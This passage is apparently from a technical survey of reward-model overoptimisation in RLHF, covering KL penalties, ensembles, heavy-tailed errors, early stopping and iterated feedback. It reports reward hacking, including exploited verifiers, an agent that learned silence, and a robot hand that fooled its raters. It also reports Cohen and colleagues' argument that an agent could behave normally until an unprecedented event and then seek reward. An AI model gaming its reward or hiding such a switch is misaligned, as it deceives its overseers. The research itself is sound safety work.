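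The parallel is limited because the next state in language-model training is just the old text plus the new token, so there are no dynamics to predict and no simulated states that drift away from the real ones. All the error is in the reward, and a faulty reward can cause wrong rankings that no faulty dynamics model could, as in the example of the two buttons. Running the new policy is easy but does not reveal the error, because finding out what people think of its answers requires more human judgements. RLHF therefore resembles offline learning while the reward model stays fixed.

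### A penalty for leaving the starting model

RLHF usually subtracts a penalty from each answer's reward:

score = r(answer) − β log( π(answer) / π₀(answer) )

Here π₀ is the starting model and β is a weight that the user chooses. The average of the logarithm over answers sampled from π is the KL divergence of π from π₀. The usual training algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), also discourages large changes from one update to the next, but only the KL penalty is measured from the starting model and so limits the total policy shift.

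*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives the policy that maximises this score. It gives each answer a probability proportional to

π₀(answer) × exp( r(answer) / β )

Suppose the starting model produces one bad answer for every 1,000 good ones, and the reward model scores the bad answer 1 point higher. With β = 0.2, the exponential multiplies the odds of the bad answer by 148, and the best policy under the penalty produces it 13% of the time. With β = 0.1, the odds are multiplied by about 22,000, and the best policy produces it 96% of the time. The penalty suppresses rare answers whether or not their scores are wrong, so a weight that suppresses a reward error also suppresses an equally rare improvement.

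### True reward rises, then falls

Asking people to judge many policies would be expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human judges with a reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised a language model against each small reward model and used the gold score as the true reward. They optimised with both PPO and best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score from the small reward model.

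As the policy moved away from the starting model, the gold score first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b as fitted constants, the curves were:

- best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b·log d)

According to these formulas, the gain in gold score falls back to zero at four times the KL divergence of its peak for best-of-n, and at about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

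Larger reward models slowed the decline, and training on more comparisons generally helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 learned almost nothing. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at nearly the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion.

The KL penalty had no measurable benefit beyond that of stopping early. At any distance from the starting model, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, while the small reward model's score was higher with it. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on training settings. They also found that PPO's built-in constraint on each update seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit KL penalty, and they could not explain why.

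A KL limit that is safe for one method may not suit another. Best-of-n with 60,000 samples has a KL divergence of only about 10 nats (units based on natural logarithms), while reinforcement learning needs a much larger divergence for a similar gain. Without a penalty, the KL divergence in reinforcement learning grew roughly with the square of the number of updates, as expected from many small steps in the same direction.

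The same rise and fall appears in methods that train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as the true reward. It found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, with half the error of a quadratic function of the KL divergence.

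### How far ensembles help

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the gold-model experiment with ensembles of five reward models. They also ran a version with 25% of the labels reversed to imitate disagreement among human judges. They compared three ways to combine the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance.

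Suppose five reward models all score a good answer 1.5, while four of them score a bad answer 1 and the fifth scores it 6. Ranking by mean score selects the bad answer, 2 to 1.5, while ranking by lowest score selects the good one, 1.5 to 1. Subtracting 0.5 times the variance from the mean also selects the good answer, because the bad answer's variance of 4 reduces its score to 0. If all five models score the bad answer 6, all three rules select it.

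With best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, the gold score did not fall with either cautious rule, but it did fall with the ensemble mean when the labels were noisy. The ensembles also improved the final gold score over a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

Coste and colleagues found that, with PPO, the cautious rules reduced the decline but stopped it only when combined with a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered performance substantially. The two safeguards therefore worked better together than the KL penalty did alone. The models' disagreement supports this explanation. With noisy labels, the variance among the models rose to about 2.5 times its initial value when the policy maximised their mean, but to only about 1.2 times under the variance penalty.

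This setting may favour ensembles, because the judge is also a reward model. If the judge shares an error with all five members of the ensemble, exploiting that error is scored as a real improvement.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences for two of their three tasks and looked directly for errors that reward models share. At each of three model sizes, they pretrained five language models with different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times on each task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. One kind of ensemble combined reward models from different pretraining runs, and the other combined models that differed only in fine-tuning, as Coste and colleagues' ensembles did.

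Eisenstein and colleagues also had to make scores from different models comparable before combining them. Comparisons determine only the difference between two answers' scores, so adding 5 to all of one model's scores for a question would not change its predictions. With such offsets, the lowest or median score across models would mean little. The researchers therefore added a training term that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero.

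The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. But when each model picked the best of 16 answers, two models with different pretraining chose different answers more than half the time on both tasks with human preferences. Models that shared their pretraining were more likely to overrate the same answers. As with dynamics models, good accuracy on held-out data did not prevent a search from exploiting a model's errors.

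In one summarisation test, the largest reward models chose the best of 64 summaries, and a still larger reward model judged how often these beat summaries from the starting model:

| Reward model | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% |
| Ensemble with shared pretraining | 87.3% |
| Ensemble with different pretraining | 90% |

In reinforcement learning, the larger model's estimate of the true score fell least often when the reward models had different pretraining, but even then it fell with the smallest reward models. A separate language model that had not seen the preference data found more declines, which suggests that a judge trained on the same comparisons misses some of the exploitation.

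Every member of an ensemble could reward the same flaw. In training for helpful answers, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the source. When the reward was factual accuracy instead, they became shorter and left out numbers, because a summary with few claims contains few errors. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles capture uncertainty well when the choice between answers is close but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the models may extrapolate the same way.

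*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies the worst-case rule to several policies fitted to parts of the preference data, treating each policy's preference for an answer as an estimate of the answer's reward.

### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments mostly agree with Gao and colleagues' result on the KL penalty. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B against a judge built from the larger Qwen3-14B, using penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. According to a stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, all the policies exploited the training judge in much the same way as one trained without a penalty.

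*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that steering the policy towards flat regions, where small changes to its parameters barely affect its reward, worked better than a KL penalty across several kinds of language-model training. The paper also derives a link between flatness and the accuracy of the reward model.

The same paper found that resetting the penalty's reference, so that the policy is no longer tied to the starting model, led to flatter regions where the reward model was more accurate. This is surprising because a reset without new data removes the limit on total policy shift. It suggests that the reward model's accuracy depends on more than distance from the starting model.

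Developers now train many language models on rewards that a program can verify, for example by checking a final answer or running tests. These rewards can also be wrong, because a bad solution may pass the check. A KL penalty does little to prevent this. All passing answers get the same reward, so the best policy under the penalty keeps their relative odds from the starting model. If 5% of the starting model's passing answers are bad solutions, 5% of the best policy's passing answers are too, whatever the penalty weight β.

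Whether it is good to preserve the starting model's mix of exploits and other responses depends on what training would do otherwise. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), ordinary training was already reducing the share of exploits. Raising the KL weight to 0.3 cancelled that reduction and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. In other settings, training without a KL penalty made exploits more common, so keeping the starting model's mix would have been better.

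### Rare answers with enormous rewards

Even a very small KL divergence may allow a large increase in predicted reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this happens when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. A policy can then produce a few answers with enormous scores and leave the rest almost unchanged.

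The invented example below compares two distributions of scores under the starting model. The chance of a score above x is 1/x² in the heavy-tailed distribution and e⁻ˣ in the light-tailed one. In each row, the new policy writes high-scoring answers just often enough to raise the average score by about 10 or more.

| Score of the rare answers | How often the new policy writes them | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
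|---|---|---|---|
| Above 100 | 1 in 10 | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| Above 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| Above 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

With a heavy tail, the search can get the same gain with almost no KL divergence by choosing rarer and more extreme answers. If the high scores are errors, people see no improvement, because nearly all the answers are the same as before. With a light tail, the gain still requires a KL divergence of about 10 nats. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors and the true reward are light-tailed and independent of each other, and the true reward has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit.

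Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one based on a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the other, Starling 7B-alpha, with 7 billion parameters. Scores for random text and for text from a chat model mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one was so improbable that using it in 1% of answers would require a KL divergence of more than 13 nats and raise the average score by less than 0.03. The heavy-tailed failure therefore seems unlikely for these reward models, though they warn that future ones may differ.

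The reassuring theorem's independence assumption probably fails in practice. For instance, if a reward model overrates long answers, its error depends on length, and an answer's real quality may too. A bounded reward rules out the heavy-tailed failure, but a policy can still exploit a bounded reward, such as a pass-or-fail one. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

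### An imitator that rules nothing out

Keeping a policy close to its starting model may fail as a safeguard if that model is itself flawed. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) considers an agent that must stay close to a model trained to imitate trusted people. Even a good imitator gives some probability to actions that those people would never take. If it gives 1% to such an action, its KL error as a predictor of the people is only 0.01 nats, so training barely corrects the error. But an agent that always takes the action has a KL divergence of just 4.6 nats from the imitator, while its divergence from the people is infinite.

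Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable explanation of the recorded behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. The argument runs as follows:

1. Take any explanation of how the people behave. Another program behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, and then seeks maximum reward.
2. The recorded data fit both programs equally well, so no amount of such data lowers the weight of the second relative to the first.
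3. The second program is longer only by what it takes to describe the event and the search for reward. If that is 20 bits, the imitator gives such switches at least about a millionth of its total weight.
4. An agent that waits for the event and then switches therefore has a KL divergence of at most about 14 nats from the imitator, however long it runs afterwards.

More data help only because the simplest event that has not yet happened becomes harder to describe, and this happens extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues also show that total variation distance, which many of the earlier proofs use, is a worse limit than KL divergence. An agent that maximises reward under a total variation limit increases the probability only of actions that maximise the faulty reward, even if the reference is the trusted policy itself. A finite KL divergence at least excludes any action that has zero probability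 under the reference.

One experiment tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open language model. The agent played a teacher, and the unmodified Mixtral played the student and served as the imitator. A small sentiment model provided the reward by scoring how positive the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, and the agent's design kept its total KL divergence within 10 or 20 nats.

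With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply received a neutral reward of 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more replies. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few turns, because once a conversation is silent, Mixtral assigns a high probability to further silence. With 10 nats, the agent did the same less consistently. GPT-3.5 judged the original Mixtral to be the better teacher in 89% of comparisons with the 20-nat agent and 85% with the 10-nat agent.

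A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps saying nothing in even that share of real conversations. They therefore think the agent was much further from human behaviour than from the model of it. Longer conversations with the same total KL budget had a lower KL divergence per token, but the share of empty replies stayed about the same or rose, so a low divergence per token is little reassurance.

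The experiment used one language model and a crude reward, and a reward model that scored silence badly would have prevented this particular result. Cohen and colleagues say that the systems of the time were too weak to show the predicted failure exactly. The experiment confirms that an agent can redirect an imitator into simple, inhuman behaviour with little divergence from the imitator's policy, but it does not confirm their further claim that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple because they are nearly optimal.

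They propose a more cautious imitator. It keeps every explanation that is still plausible enough and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose three explanations give actions A, B and C the following probabilities:

| Explanation | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Cautious imitator | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |

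The cautious probabilities add up to 0.9, and the imitator asks a person for help the remaining 10% of the time. If the true explanation is among those it keeps, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the trusted people do. Any policy within a KL limit of the imitator is then within the same limit of the trusted people.

No one yet knows how to compute such an imitator at scale. An ensemble might approximate it, but where a catastrophe is possible, Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on one without a strong argument that its members cover every relevant possibility. Staying close to human behaviour would also limit how far the agent could surpass people, and the agent would sometimes need help instead of acting. It would need help less often over time, since the sum of the cubes of the probabilities of needing help is finite.

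### Stopping early and measuring different distances

If the true reward usually rises before it falls, stopping optimisation at the right moment could keep the gain. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often such a fall occurs. They paired true and faulty reward functions in small artificial environments, such as grids and random networks of states, and optimised the faulty one with increasing strength. The true return fell from an earlier peak in 19.3% of the experiments.

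They derive a stopping method that provably avoids the fall in true return. In a finite environment, each reward function corresponds to a direction in the space of state and action frequencies. Suppose the true reward's direction is at most 30° from the faulty reward's. A policy change within 60° of the faulty direction then cannot lower the true return. The search can at first move straight along the faulty direction, but it bends away as some frequencies reach zero. Stopping before the bend exceeds 60° avoids a loss, though it may give up later gains. Applying this to RLHF would require a reliable limit on the angle between human approval and the reward model, which is hard to obtain.

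Closeness can also refer to the states a policy visits rather than the actions it chooses. Suppose a robot's new policy differs from the old one at a single step out of 1,000, where it presses a switch 50% of the time instead of 1%, and the switch changes everything that follows. The average KL divergence per step is only 0.0016, but half the trials now go through situations that the old policy reached in 1% of them. Laidlaw and colleagues, in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), therefore compare how often two policies visit each state and action, and they replace KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence:

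χ² = sum over states and actions of (new frequency − old frequency)² / old frequency

Their bound also uses r, the correlation between the true and faulty rewards under the starting policy. With both rewards measured in standard deviations under that policy, one can write it as

true gain ≥ [ predicted gain − √( (1 − r²) χ² ) ] / r

For r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a predicted gain of 1 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5. This bound can therefore guarantee an improvement, which Janner and colleagues' bound for dynamics models never could. However, using it requires knowing r and estimating state frequencies, which is difficult for a large model.

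Kwa and colleagues point out that KL divergence has the same weakness with heavy tails when applied to state frequencies. Chi-squared divergence penalizes changes in rare events more heavily. In the heavy-tailed example above, it is about 100 in every row, while the KL divergence falls almost to zero. Measuring divergence over states instead of actions matters less for a language model that only writes text, because the state already contains all earlier actions. The KL divergence of a whole answer therefore measures how much the distribution of finished texts has changed.

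### New feedback between rounds

Training can also alternate with fresh human comparisons of the new policy's answers, much as a robot collects new data after each round of updates. Gao and colleagues use their formula to estimate the benefit. If k rounds each cover an equal part of the distance d, and the constants a and b stay the same, the final gold score is b·d·log k higher than with a single round. Going from one round to four adds about 1.4bd, and going from four to sixteen adds the same amount. The formula must fail for very short rounds, since it would otherwise imply unlimited gains.

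*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds of RLHF with a gold reward model. Overoptimisation shrank with each round as the reward models improved, but the gains began to level off after three rounds. Restarting each round from the original model was the most robust choice, although it left the policy less room to improve. BREMEN also restarts its search each round, but from a policy trained to imitate the latest data.

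It is less clear which answers people should compare. In a 2022 experiment by Gleave and Irving, described in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), choosing comparisons by ensemble disagreement, a measure of uncertainty, worked no better than choosing them at random. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) raises the related question of how far a policy can safely move for a given amount of preference data, which earlier studies had mostly left open.

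Automated corrections can be made more often than human ones. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) has a language model inspect the policy's answers during training and write penalties for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage. In clinical counselling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone kept raising the reward model's score but eventually lowered results on outside tests. With the penalties, training could continue for longer and gave better results, even after the researchers had retrained the reward model on the habits they had found. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) instead lets the reward model adapt to the policy's internal activity, after a case of a reward model learning to favour answers that contained apologies.

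New feedback should correct a habit such as constant silence, because the people comparing the answers would see it. It offers less protection against the switch that Cohen and colleagues describe, because an agent waiting for an unprecedented event gives people only normal answers to judge before then. New feedback also cannot correct mistakes in people's judgements. Gao and colleagues cite a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. People who were fooled by the first recordings might approve of later ones too.
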